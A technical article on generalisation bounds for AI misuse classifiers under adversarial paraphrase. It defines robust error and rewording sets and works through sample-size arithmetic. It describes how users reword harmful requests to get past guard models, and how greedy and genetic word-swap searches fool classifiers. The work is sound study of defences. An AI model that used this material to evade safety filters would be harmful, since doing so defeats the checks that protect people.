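# Generalisation bounds for misuse classifiers under adversarial paraphrase

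## The classifier, the rewording user and the error to be bounded

A misuse classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system as harmful or harmless. Engineers also call it a guard model or a safety filter, and they usually place it in front of a chatbot or agent to screen requests before they reach the larger model. A generalisation bound is a theorem from learning theory that gives an upper limit on how often a classifier trained on a sample of past cases will err on new ones. The classical bounds assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old. A user can break that assumption by rewording a harmful request, while keeping its aim, until the classifier lets it through. Over the past decade, theorists have proved bounds for inputs that an adversary may alter before they reach the classifier, with doctored images as the standard example. Most of these theorems are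 not about language, but they allow almost any kind of alteration, so they also cover paraphrase under conditions that real requests may or may not meet.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a recent misuse classifier. The model reads a prompt and outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe, along with a policy category. The application around it then decides whether to block the request, pass it, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Such a classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. By its developers' measurements, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones, on average over seven public benchmarks. Lowering one of these error rates tends to raise the other, because harmful and harmless requests share a lot of vocabulary, as when an arsonist and a fire investigator both write about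 accelerants.

### From ordinary error to robust error

Take a request as somebody would have written it without trying to get round anything. This is the base request, x, and y is its correct label. The theory treats the pair (x, y) as a random draw from an unknown distribution D, roughly the traffic that the system receives. The ordinary error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels such a draw:

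R(h) = P[ h(x) ≠ y ]

Now let the user reword. For each base request x, the analyst fixes a rewording set U(x), which contains all the wordings that the attacker may put in place of x. (What belongs in it is a hard question in its own right.) Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, requires only that U(x) not be empty. His usual example is an image in which the attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, so reading U(x) as a set of paraphrases is an application of his definition and not something he studies. The robust error is

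R_U(h) = E[ max over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ]

with the expectation over random draws of (x, y). It helps to read this from the inside out. The term 1{h(z) ≠ y} is the loss on one wording z: it equals 1 if h mislabels z and 0 otherwise. The maximum takes the worst wording in the set, so it jumps to 1 as soon as a single allowed wording fools the classifier. The expectation then averages over base requests. Robust error is therefore the probability that a random base request has at least one allowed rewording that h gets wrong. If U(x) contains nothing but x, it reduces to the ordinary error. If U(x) contains x and other wordings besides, it can only be equal or larger.

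A toy example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose traffic consists of five equally likely requests, each with three allowed wordings, including the base wording.

| Request | Correct verdict | Base wording | Second wording | Third wording | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | block | block | pass (wrong) | block | 1 |
| B | block | block | block | pass (wrong) | 1 |
| C | block | block | block | block | 0 |
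| D | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| E | pass | pass | block (wrong) | pass | 1 |

The classifier handles every base wording correctly, so its ordinary error is 0. It mislabels three of the fifteen wordings, so a tester who picked wordings at random would report an error of 20%. The robust error is 60%, because the three mistakes fall on three different requests. If all three had fallen on request A, ordinary and robust error would both have been 20%.

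The definition counts request E as an error, even though nobody with a harmless question goes looking for a wording that will get it blocked. An analyst who finds this too harsh can restrict U(E) to the base wording, which lowers the robust error to 40%. The same change would not be justified for requests A and B. The definition is also strict in that it counts a request as an error even if only one wording in a million gets through, however long a user would need to find it.

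### Samples, classes and rates

Nobody can compute R_U(h) exactly, because nobody knows D. A developer has a training sample of n labelled base requests, and the error on that sample is the share of requests with at least one wording that h gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between this error and the error on new requests.

Under a typical bound, if n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the learner's classifier has error at most ε above some benchmark. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) format, where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) describes it as a relation between the excess error, the chance of exceeding it, and the sample size. Given any two, the theorem yields the third. The δ is needed because a random sample can be unrepresentative.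 For example, a thousand requests drawn at random might contain no fraud.

The benchmark comes from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers from which the learner chooses or with which the theorem compares it. An example is the set of classifiers produced by all possible weight settings of a given neural network. A larger class is more likely to contain a good classifier, but also more likely to contain one that fits the sample by accident. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures this risk of accidental fit. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a finished guard model gives each request a harm score and the developer only picks the cut-off above which to block. Moving the cut-off can block or pass any single request, but no cut-off blocks one request and passes another with a higher score, so this class has d = 1.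 The class of all weight settings of the network that produces the score has a far larger d. If d is infinite, no learner has a PAC guarantee for the class.

The most natural learning rule, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Its robust counterpart, RERM, picks the member that errs on the fewest training requests when each is replaced by its worst allowed rewording. In practice, developers approximate RERM by adversarial training, which means training the model on the examples together with altered versions chosen to fool it. Montasser (2026) treats adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. However, RERM can fail in cases where another learner succeeds.

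How much data a learner needs depends heavily on whether the class contains a perfect classifier. In the realizable case, some member has zero error, or zero robust error when there is an attacker. The agnostic case makes no such assumption, and the learner's error is compared with that of the best member. Realizability is a strong assumption for a misuse classifier, because one setting of the weights would have to give the right verdict on every allowed wording of practically every request.

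For ordinary error the two sample sizes are, up to constant factors,

- realizable: n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε
- agnostic: n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

With d = 100 and ε = 1%, the figure is 10,000 requests in the realizable case and a million in the agnostic case, ignoring the constants and the δ term. Halving ε doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

The square comes from sampling noise in the observed error rates. In the realizable case the learner can discard any classifier that makes even one mistake on the sample. A classifier with error ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn), so a sample of order 1/ε is enough to rule it out. In the agnostic case every candidate makes mistakes, so the learner has to tell a classifier with, say, 10% error from one with 10% + ε. Their observed error rates fluctuate by around 1/√n, which drops below ε only once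 n exceeds roughly 1/ε².

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, cover both cases with one formula. Let b be the lowest error in the class. Their learner's error is at most

b + C · ( √( b(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

When b = 0, the square root vanishes and the excess shrinks like d/n. When b is well above zero, the square root dominates and the excess shrinks like √(d/n). A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better in general, apart from the constant C. But that constant is 7 × 10⁸ in the theorem as stated, so even with d = 1 the formula guarantees an error below 100% only after more than a billion examples. The rates are therefore useful for judging how data requirements grow, but not for deciding how many requests a company should label.

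A proper learner must output a member of the class, whereas an improper learner may combine several members, for instance by a vote. Improper learners can do better even without an attacker. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that in the realizable case an optimal learner can split the sample into three blocks, train a classifier with no training errors on each, and take the majority vote. A single classifier that fits the whole sample can do worse. In the agnostic case, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that every proper learner falls short by a factor of √ln(1/b) when one tracks how the error depends on b. Few practitioners would notice losses this small, but the gap between proper and improper learners can be much wider with an attacker.

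If a company's policy settles the right label of every request, the labels contain no noise, even when no classifier in the class reproduces the policy exactly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that noiseless labels reduce the required sample size from the agnostic order of 1/ε² to order 1/ε only if the class has a finite diameter K, meaning that no two members disagree on more than K inputs. The sample size then carries a factor of K^(1/3). With infinite diameter, there are classes of every VC dimension d that still need d/ε² examples. Two classifiers of free text can disagree on an astronomical number of prompts, so a clear policy probably does little to reduce the number of examples needed here.

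### When harmful requests are rare

The overall error used so far combines both kinds of mistake, which makes it a poor measure for misuse classifiers. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier that passes everything is wrong on only 0.1% of requests. Its robust error is also 0.1%, because rewording a request never changes its output. It therefore counts as highly robust under the definition above, even though it stops no harmful requests.

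On the same million requests, a classifier with HaloGuard's benchmark rates would catch 905 of the 1,000 harmful ones. It would also block 4.3% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or nearly 43,000. Its overall error would be 4.3%, about 43 times that of the classifier that blocks nothing. These figures are only illustrative, since benchmark rates may not hold on live traffic. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

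The arithmetic behind this is short. Write p for the share of requests that are harmful. Then

overall error = p × (miss rate) + (1 − p) × (false-block rate)

Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, point out that when p is tiny the miss rate hardly affects the total error, so a learner that minimises overall error often ends up predicting the majority class every time. Bounds on overall error have the same weakness, because an overall error of at most ε still allows a miss rate as high as ε/p. When p = 0.001, a classifier can miss every harmful request and still satisfy a 1% bound. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% this way requires ε to be at most 0.0001.

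The remedy is to bound the two errors separately. With rewording included, they become

- robust miss rate = P[ h passes some z in U(x), given that x is harmful ]
- robust false-block rate = P[ h blocks some z in U(x), given that x is harmless ]

In the toy case these are two in three and one in two. Developers already treat the two separately when they tune a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose those that caught the most jailbreaks (requests built to get past safeguards) while keeping false positives under fixed caps. One cap limited the rise to 0.5% on a set of multi-turn user queries. The resulting system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations.

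Statisticians call minimising misses subject to a false-block rate of at most α Neyman–Pearson classification. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, derive how fast a learner can approach the best achievable miss rate when it knows the distribution of harmless cases. For any class with d of 3 or more, the worst-case excess is of order √(d/n₁), where n₁ counts only the harmful examples. More harmless examples help the developer respect the cap but do not otherwise reduce misses. Cut-offs on a single score are an exception, because the developer can simply lower the cut-off until false blocks reach the cap. Adjusting the threshold of a finished guard model therefore takes few harmful examples or none, but training the model that produces the score takes many.

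Aghbalou and colleagues reach a similar count by bounding the balanced error, which gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight whatever their frequency. Their bound shrinks like 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of examples from the rare class. With a million labelled requests and p = 0.001, np is 1,000 and the bound is of order 3%, whereas the usual 1/√n would give 0.1%. Earlier bounds for imbalanced data shrank like 1/(p√n), which equals 1 in this example and so guarantees nothing.

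A developer can collect or generate more harmful examples than traffic supplies. HaloGuard's corpus, for example, is mostly synthetic, and about 35% of its 1,259,451 records are harmful. Adding harmful examples raises n₁, but a bound computed from them applies to harmful requests drawn from the same distribution, and people who misuse the system may write differently.

Neither Kalan and Kpotufe nor Aghbalou and colleagues consider an attacker. Extending their reasoning to rewording means replacing the ordinary loss with the worst loss over U(x). Harmful examples are still the scarce resource, but the dimension in the formula becomes the VC dimension of the set of worst-case losses, which Montasser's thesis shows can be much larger than d.

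### What the bounds take for granted

This setup and the later bounds assume that base requests are drawn independently from one distribution, which is the same in training and in use. The attacker may reword a request after it is drawn, but does not choose the request or tamper with the training sample. Montasser states that robustness to a corrupted training set is a separate problem.

The rewording set U(x) also has to be defined before a bound can be proved. The bound covers only the wordings in U(x), so a user who evades the classifier with a wording outside it has not contradicted the theorem, even if the harm is the same.

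Finally, every wording in U(x) must deserve the same label as x, because the formula compares the verdict on z with y, the label of the original request. If someone softens a request for an arson plan until it becomes a question about fire insurance, they have asked for something else. That wording does not belong in U(x), so a benign verdict on it is not an error.

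## How a set of allowed rewordings is defined

The definition of robust error leaves U(x) unspecified. A theorem requires a rule more precise than "the same request in other words", one that determines whether any given wording may replace a given base request. Researchers have tried synonym lists, limits on the number of edits, distance in an embedding space, the output of a paraphrasing model, and human judgments. The choice of rule affects which paraphrases are allowed and whether a defender can check them all. A defender who can list the whole set can run the classifier on every member and learn for certain whether any of them fools it. If the defender can only search the set, the search may find a member that fools the classifier, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

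Every wording in U(x) must keep the correct label of x, which is not quite the same as keeping its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that tells modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes the correct label. With misuse, the more common mismatch is a change in meaning that leaves the label the same. Requests for help burning down a barn and burning down a warehouse mean different things, but a classifier should block both. Most definitions still aim to preserve meaning, probably because meaning is easier to ask people about.

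### Swapping words and editing characters

The simplest rule gives each word a list of synonyms and limits how many words the attacker may swap. This caps the Hamming distance between the original and the reworded text, which is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a language model's verdict is stable under such swaps. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and from words with similar embeddings.

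Suppose a request has 20 words, each word has 5 synonyms, and the attacker may make at most 3 swaps. There is 1 way to change nothing. There are 20 ways to choose one word, 190 ways to choose two and 1,140 ways to choose three, and each chosen word can become any of 5 others. The total is

1 + 20 × 5 + 190 × 5² + 1,140 × 5³ = 147,351

A classifier that handles a thousand wordings a second would check these in about two and a half minutes. Without the limit, each of the 20 positions can hold the original word or any of its 5 synonyms. That gives 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, wordings, which the same classifier would need roughly 116,000 years to check.

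For a request of L words the unrestricted count is 6^L, and its logarithm is

log(6^L) = L × log 6

Every extra word therefore multiplies the count by 6 and adds about 0.78 to its base-10 logarithm. A 40-word request has about 1.3 × 10³¹ wordings. With the limit of 3 swaps it has only 1,254,701, because the restricted count grows roughly like the cube of the length. Some bounds depend on the logarithm of the count, which stays manageable even when the count is enormous.

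When a set is too large to list, the defender has to search it for wordings that fool the classifier. Morris and colleagues compared two search methods on film reviews, using the same rules for allowed swaps. A greedy search fooled the classifier on 91.1% of the reviews after 77 queries on average, while a genetic algorithm fooled it on 95.0% but needed about 3,226. So for at least 3.9% of the reviews, the greedy search missed an allowed wording that fooled the classifier.

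Synonym lists omit most of what people do when they rephrase something, such as changing the word order, turning a question into a statement, or merging two sentences. They can also allow rewordings that change the meaning, because few synonyms are exact. Wang and colleagues illustrate the fragility of language models with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". When "polite" replaces that word, the model's classification of the sentence changes from positive to mixed. But "polite" is less warm than "thoughtful", so a careful reader might also judge the new sentence to be mixed.

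The formal guarantee covers every text within a given Hamming distance of the original, including texts whose new words are not on a synonym list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word request has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ versions with exactly three words changed, and most of them are nonsense or ask for something else.

Edit distance extends the idea to insertions and deletions. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and it can also be defined over whole words. A 100-character request in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space has about 5,300 neighbours at distance one and roughly 14 million at distance two, so a defender can list the full set only when the distance limit is very small. Checking whether a given string belongs to the set is easy at any limit.

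Edit distance covers typing errors, which preserve meaning as long as a reader can correct them, but it is otherwise a poor guide to meaning. "Book a table for 2" and "Book a table for 12" differ by one character. "How do I get moss off my patio?" and "What removes green growth from paving stones?" are nearly the same request but share almost no words. Morris and colleagues note that attacks using general paraphrase usually set no limit on edit distance.

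### Sets built on meaning

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector of m numbers, called its embedding, and places texts with similar meanings near one another. Writing φ for the encoder, the analyst can allow every wording whose embedding lies within a radius r of the original:

U(x) = { z : distance(φ(z), φ(x)) ≤ r }

This set can contain wordings that share no words with x. Morris and colleagues used a version of it as one of several filters on word swaps, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences, or an angle of at most about 11 degrees. Errors in the encoder lead to errors in the set, which leaves out real paraphrases that the encoder places far from x and includes unrelated requests that it places nearby. On a standard benchmark, the similarity scores of one widely used encoder had a correlation of 0.782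 with human ratings, and a model tuned for the task reached 0.865.

A defender can test whether a wording lies in the ball by encoding it, but there is no known method for listing all the texts whose embeddings fall inside. The defender can also search the ball as a continuous space, but most of its points are not the embedding of any text, so a point that the classifier gets wrong may not correspond to any request that someone could type.

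*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector for image-model prompts on benign examples only. The detector learns a single radius R around a fixed centre and flags any prompt whose embedding falls outside it. The resulting region covers harmless prompts in general, not the rewordings of one request. By the triangle inequality, though, if a harmful request's embedding lies at a distance D greater than R from the centre, the detector also flags every wording whose embedding is less than D − R from the request's. Whether those wordings include the paraphrases that matter again depends on the encoder.

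A third approach is to let a language model write the paraphrases. A language model that samples freely assigns some positive probability to every string of words, so the set needs a limit. The analyst can set a cut-off τ and admit only wordings with a probability of at least τ. Since probabilities sum to at most 1, the set has at most 1/τ members. The cut-off has to be tiny, though. If a model assigns each word of a 20-word paraphrase a probability of one half, the whole paraphrase has a probability of about one in a million.

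In practice, researchers sample a handful of rewordings and filter them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword factual questions and maths problems, sometimes in a set tone such as formal or casual. They discarded near copies and kept a rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for the same thing as the original and a second model found that each version implied the other. On a set of school maths problems, this left an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question. A defender can easily list a set that small, but it omits any rewording the model did not write. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat the instability they measured as a lower bound on what real users would cause.

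Finally, the analyst can allow any rewording that human judges call equivalent. This definition comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "the same request", and it does not depend on a particular encoder or paraphraser. However, nobody can list every member of the set, and checking a single one takes several people and some time. People can still search the set. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) tested whether humans could fool a classifier by swapping words while keeping the meaning. The participants found many such swaps. Their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms and preserved sentiment no better, but they took far less computation to produce.

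The verdicts also depend on what the judges are asked. Morris and colleagues advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead ask whether the changes preserve the original meaning.

### Coverage against meaning

Each of these rules has a setting that controls how wide the set is, such as the number of swaps, the radius or the strictness of a judge. A wide set includes wordings that change the request, while a narrow one leaves out real paraphrases. A later section covers the effect of these omissions.

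In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured this trade-off for a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, which they used both to paraphrase texts and to judge whether each paraphrase kept its meaning. They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, counting a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The judge accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 were equivalent (64% precision), and rejected another 145 equivalent pairs (57% recall). Accepting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.98 raised precision to 92% and lowered recall to 6.5%, so the resulting set contains few false paraphrases but omits more than 90% of the true ones.

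Morris and colleagues found the same tension with word swaps. They raised the required similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences, and added a grammar check, until human judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. From 9,595 film reviews, the looser rules had produced 7,382 altered texts that fooled a classifier, while the stricter rules produced 825. Some of the excluded texts were not paraphrases, such as one in which a "romantic ride" had become a "sappy motorbike". The counts don't show how many of the others were valid paraphrases.

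A better encoder or judge would ease this conflict, but part of it would remain, because closeness in meaning does not carry over from one step to the next. Take the request "Recommend a cheap hotel near the station" and change one adjective at a time:

cheap → budget → no-frills → simple → understated → tasteful → elegant

A judge who saw only one pair of neighbouring requests would probably accept it, but someone who asks for an elegant hotel does not want the same thing as someone who asks for a cheap one. If the attacker could apply the synonym lists repeatedly, a limit on the number of changed words would not prevent this drift, because the last request differs from the first by only one word.

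If every step has length at most r, six steps can cover a distance of up to 6r. If "means the same as" had to hold along the whole chain, both ends would fall into one group, and with longer chains that group would soon include almost every request. Rewording sets therefore cannot divide requests into separate groups. Each set needs a centre, which is the base request, and a limit on how far a wording may lie from it.

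Sets defined around a central wording can overlap. If the analyst allows three steps along the chain, "simple" belongs to the sets around both "cheap" and "elegant". A classifier that had to separate budget requests from luxury ones would give "simple" the same label whichever word the user started from, so it would get one of the two cases wrong. The discussion of ambiguous requests covers how such overlaps affect the bounds.

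Experiments give mixed results on how fast meaning drifts when models paraphrase a text repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news documents, with instructions each time to preserve the full meaning. Automatic measures of similarity to the original fell quickly, and fell furthest when three different models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, after an initial drop, most models' successive paraphrases of sentences and paragraphs stayed about equally similar to the source. Meaning may therefore stabilise when a single model does all the paraphrasing, and drift again when the model changes. Neither result rules out someone deliberately changing a request's meaning step by step.

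### How often rewordings keep their meaning

The largest human test of word substitution is in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). In it, 378 people judged a selection of film and service reviews, some original and some altered with nine published methods to fool a sentiment classifier. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The 17-point gap estimates the damage better than the 28% of altered texts that people mislabelled, because they also mislabelled 11% of the originals. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants gave the altered texts an average of 2.11 for preserving meaning.

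People recovered the right label 87.5% of the time for the best method but only 55.4% for the two worst, little better than guessing between positive and negative. Changing more of the words, up to 40%, had no detectable effect on whether readers chose the right label, though it did lower the ratings for meaning. Limiting swaps keeps a set small, but this evidence gives little reason to think that it preserves the labels.

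Morris and colleagues had obtained similar ratings for two of the swapping methods. The average scores were 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means the judge agrees that the meaning was preserved.

Paraphrases written by recent language models do much better. Faghih and colleagues had five annotators check about 1,250 pairs, and the annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the question set. Agreement was lowest for school maths, where requiring a second model to approve each paraphrase raised it to about 97.7%. This requirement also reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30 with one second model and to 4.37 with another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports agreement of 96.9% to 98.0% on 1,072 pairs. On three question sets, it has the same numbers of pairs as Faghih and colleagues, and two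 of the three rates are also identical, so the two papers may well use the same annotations.

A separate check comes from *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which tests language-model agents on reworded instructions. Three annotators independently judged 328 pairs covering 29 types of paraphrase, and 319 (97.3%) kept the original task. The annotators belonged to the research group, but they judged the pairs before anyone had run the agents.

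One reason these figures differ from those of Dyrmishi and colleagues is that the earlier texts had all been selected for fooling a classifier, and changing a text's meaning is one of the easiest ways to change a classifier's verdict. The paraphrases in the later studies did not have to fool anything, whereas an attacker's rewordings do. *SECA* (2025) searches for rewordings that make a language model answer falsely, and uses another model to check that the question has stayed the same. That checker accepted every pair that the two human annotators accepted, but of all the pairs it accepted, one annotator accepted only 77% and the other only 68%.

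Even if 97.3% of paraphrases keep the original request, the rest can inflate robust error, because it depends on the worst member of the set. If each paraphrase independently has a 2.7% chance of asking for something else, a set of 9 has a 22% chance of containing at least one such paraphrase, and a set of 100 has a 94% chance. A classifier that correctly changes its verdict on that paraphrase is counted as making an error.

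A similar problem may make misuse classifiers look more fragile than they are. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on chatbot responses, not requests, and counted a flip whenever at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Among responses that a model had confidently called unsafe, 36% to 75% flipped. But their example pairs include "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". One guard model gave the first a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90. The second instruction lets authorised people in, so at least some change in the score seems fair.

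Human judgement is not a fixed standard either. *SECA*'s two annotators evidently disagreed about some pairs. The annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) often disagreed about synonym substitutions, although most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, not whether it kept the same meaning. All of these human checks used reviews, factual questions, maths problems, general sentence pairs or everyday instructions. It is still unclear how reliably people would agree that two harmful requests are the same request.

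### What the theory measures

A bound depends on the allowed rewordings only through some measure of how many there are or how far they spread. The simplest measure is a count. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) require only that each input have at most k altered versions and that the learner know them during training. They assume no measure of distance, so the k versions can be paraphrases of any kind.

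Another option is to treat wordings as points in a graph and join two when a single allowed step turns one into the other. The measure is then the number of neighbours each point has. In the 20-word example, each wording has 100 neighbours, one for each single swap. If synonyms come in closed groups of six, three steps reach all 147,351 wordings. For a ball in embedding space, theorists use its radius and the dimension of the space to calculate how many smaller balls would cover it.

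| Kind of set | Can a defender list or search it? | Quantity used in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym lists, limited swaps | Can list it if the limit is small | Count of wordings, k |
| Synonym lists, unlimited swaps | Can only search it | Logarithm of the count, proportional to length |
| Edit distance | Can list it for one or two edits, search it beyond that | Number of neighbours in a graph, and number of steps |
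| Ball in embedding space | Cannot list it; can search it, but may find points that match no text | Radius and dimension |
| Output of a paraphrasing model | Can list a sample | Count: the sample size, or at most 1/τ with a probability cut-off |
| Wordings that people judge equivalent | Cannot list it; can search it slowly, with people | Number of neighbours in a graph, usually unknown |

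## Bounds that count the possible rewordings

If every request has at most k allowed wordings, k is enough to bound robust error without any measure of distance or meaning. The bound depends on k only through its logarithm.

### From k wordings to d log k

Sample sizes for ordinary error depend on d because d limits how many ways a class can label a sample. A similar bound for robust error requires a limit on the number of loss patterns. A classifier's robust loss on a labelled request is the 0 or 1 it scores on the worst allowed wording, so m labelled requests give a row of m zeros and ones. If the classifiers in the class can produce all 2^m possible rows, the class's robust losses shatter the m requests. The VC dimension of the class of robust losses is the size of the largest set they can shatter, and it replaces d in the sample sizes for RERM.

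Each of the m requests has at most k wordings, so there are at most mk wordings in total. A classifier's labels for those wordings determine its robust loss on every request. The number of loss patterns the class can produce is therefore at most the number of ways it can label mk inputs.

Sauer's lemma, a standard result of VC theory, limits that number. A class of VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most (eN/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718 and N is at least d. With d = 1 and N = 100 the limit is 271, although a hundred inputs have about 10³⁰ conceivable labellings. For N = mk the limit is (emk/d)^d. Shattering m requests takes 2^m patterns, so it is possible only if

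2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d

Taking base-2 logarithms and dividing by d gives

m/d ≤ log₂(ek) + log₂(m/d)

The left side grows much faster than the last term on the right, so m/d cannot be much larger than log₂ k. In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Qi and Wilder (2019) use a textbook lemma to solve an inequality of the same form. Here the lemma gives m < 2d log₂(4k), so the class of robust losses has a VC dimension of order d log k.

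Solving the inequality numerically gives tighter figures. The table uses the earlier example, in which each word has five synonyms.

| Length of request | Limit on swaps | Wordings, k | Dimension is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3 | 147,351 | 23d |
| 20 words | none | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 59d |
| 40 words | 3 | 1,254,701 | 26d |
| 40 words | none | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 112d |
| 1,000 words | 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 41d |
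| 1,000 words | none | about 10⁷⁷⁸ | 2,598d |

For a 20-word request, removing the limit on swaps multiplies the number of wordings by 25 billion but raises the bound on the dimension by a factor of only about 2.6. With d = 100 and ε = 1%, again ignoring constants and smaller terms, the realizable case needs 10,000 requests without an attacker, about 230,000 with three swaps, and about 590,000 with unlimited swaps. The agnostic case needs 1 million, 23 million and 59 million, respectively.

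If the number of swaps is fixed, doubling the request from 20 to 40 words adds only about 3d to the bound. Without a limit on swaps, every extra word adds about 2.6d, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to length. Because k has to cover every request, the longest prompts the system accepts determine its value, even if most users write one sentence.

These sample sizes are for RERM. With unlimited swaps, it may be feasible to collect enough data but not to search every wording of each request. The bound also limits only the generalisation gap, so if every classifier in the class has a high robust error, more data will just give a more accurate estimate of that error.

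### The game between learner and attacker

Attias and colleagues reached a bound of this kind by treating the problem as a game in which a learner tries to minimise the expected error and an attacker tries to maximise it. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers, picking one at random for each request according to fixed probabilities. The attacker sees the base request and chooses one of its k allowed versions. A mixture can help because the attacker must choose a wording without knowing which classifier will read it. Suppose a request has two wordings and each of two classifiers errs on a different one. Either classifier alone has a robust loss of 1 on that request, but an even mixture has a loss of one half.

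To find a good mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all k versions of each training request. In each round, it uses ERM to pick the classifier with the lowest weighted error, then raises the weight of every version that classifier got wrong. After at least 4n log(k)/ε² rounds, an even mixture of the chosen classifiers comes within ε of the best possible result on the n training requests. For 10,000 requests with 147,351 versions each and ε = 10%, that is about 48 million rounds, each requiring an ERM run over all the weighted versions.

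For the step from the sample to new requests, Attias and colleagues derive a sample size of order

(k log k · d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

An earlier bound by Feige, Mansour and Schapire grew like 1/ε⁴ and applied only to finite hypothesis classes. The new bound covers infinite classes, but it contains k itself, not just log k. With k = 147,351, its limit on the dimension of the loss class is about 5.5 million times d, compared with 23d above.

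The difference comes from how they count. They list the k versions of each request and treat the losses at each position in the list as a separate class. Applying Sauer's lemma to each class separately gives up to (em/d)^(dk) patterns, with k in the exponent. This allows for a different classifier at every position, although a single classifier labels them all. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, count all the wordings together, as in the derivation above, so k appears only inside a logarithm.

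The part of the proof that covers mixtures also has a problem. It relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of losses can fit random plus and minus signs. One step replaces a mixture's worst-case loss with the average of its members' worst-case losses, which raises the loss from one half to 1 in the two-classifier example. Raising a loss improves the fit where the sign is plus but worsens it where the sign is minus, so the step does not follow as written. The bound for single classifiers does not need this step.

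### The adversarial VC dimension

Counting gives only an upper limit on the dimension of the robust losses. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) study the dimension itself, which they call the adversarial VC dimension, in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They replace each classifier h with a corrupted version that outputs "harmful" if h labels every wording in U(x) harmful, "harmless" if h labels every wording harmless, and the symbol ⊥ if h gives both verdicts. The output ⊥ always counts as wrong, because the attacker can pick a wording that h labels incorrectly. The robust error of h then equals the ordinary error of its corrupted version, so the standard theory applies. If d_A is the adversarial VC dimension, RERM needs a sample of order at most (d_A log(d_A/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

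Cullina and colleagues calculate the adversarial VC dimension exactly for halfspaces. A halfspace classifier compares a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with a threshold, as the last layer of a guard model might do with an embedding. With s coordinates, the ordinary VC dimension is s + 1. If the attacker can move any input by any vector within a ball of fixed size, the number of possible moves is infinite and the counting bound is useless, but the adversarial VC dimension is still s + 1.

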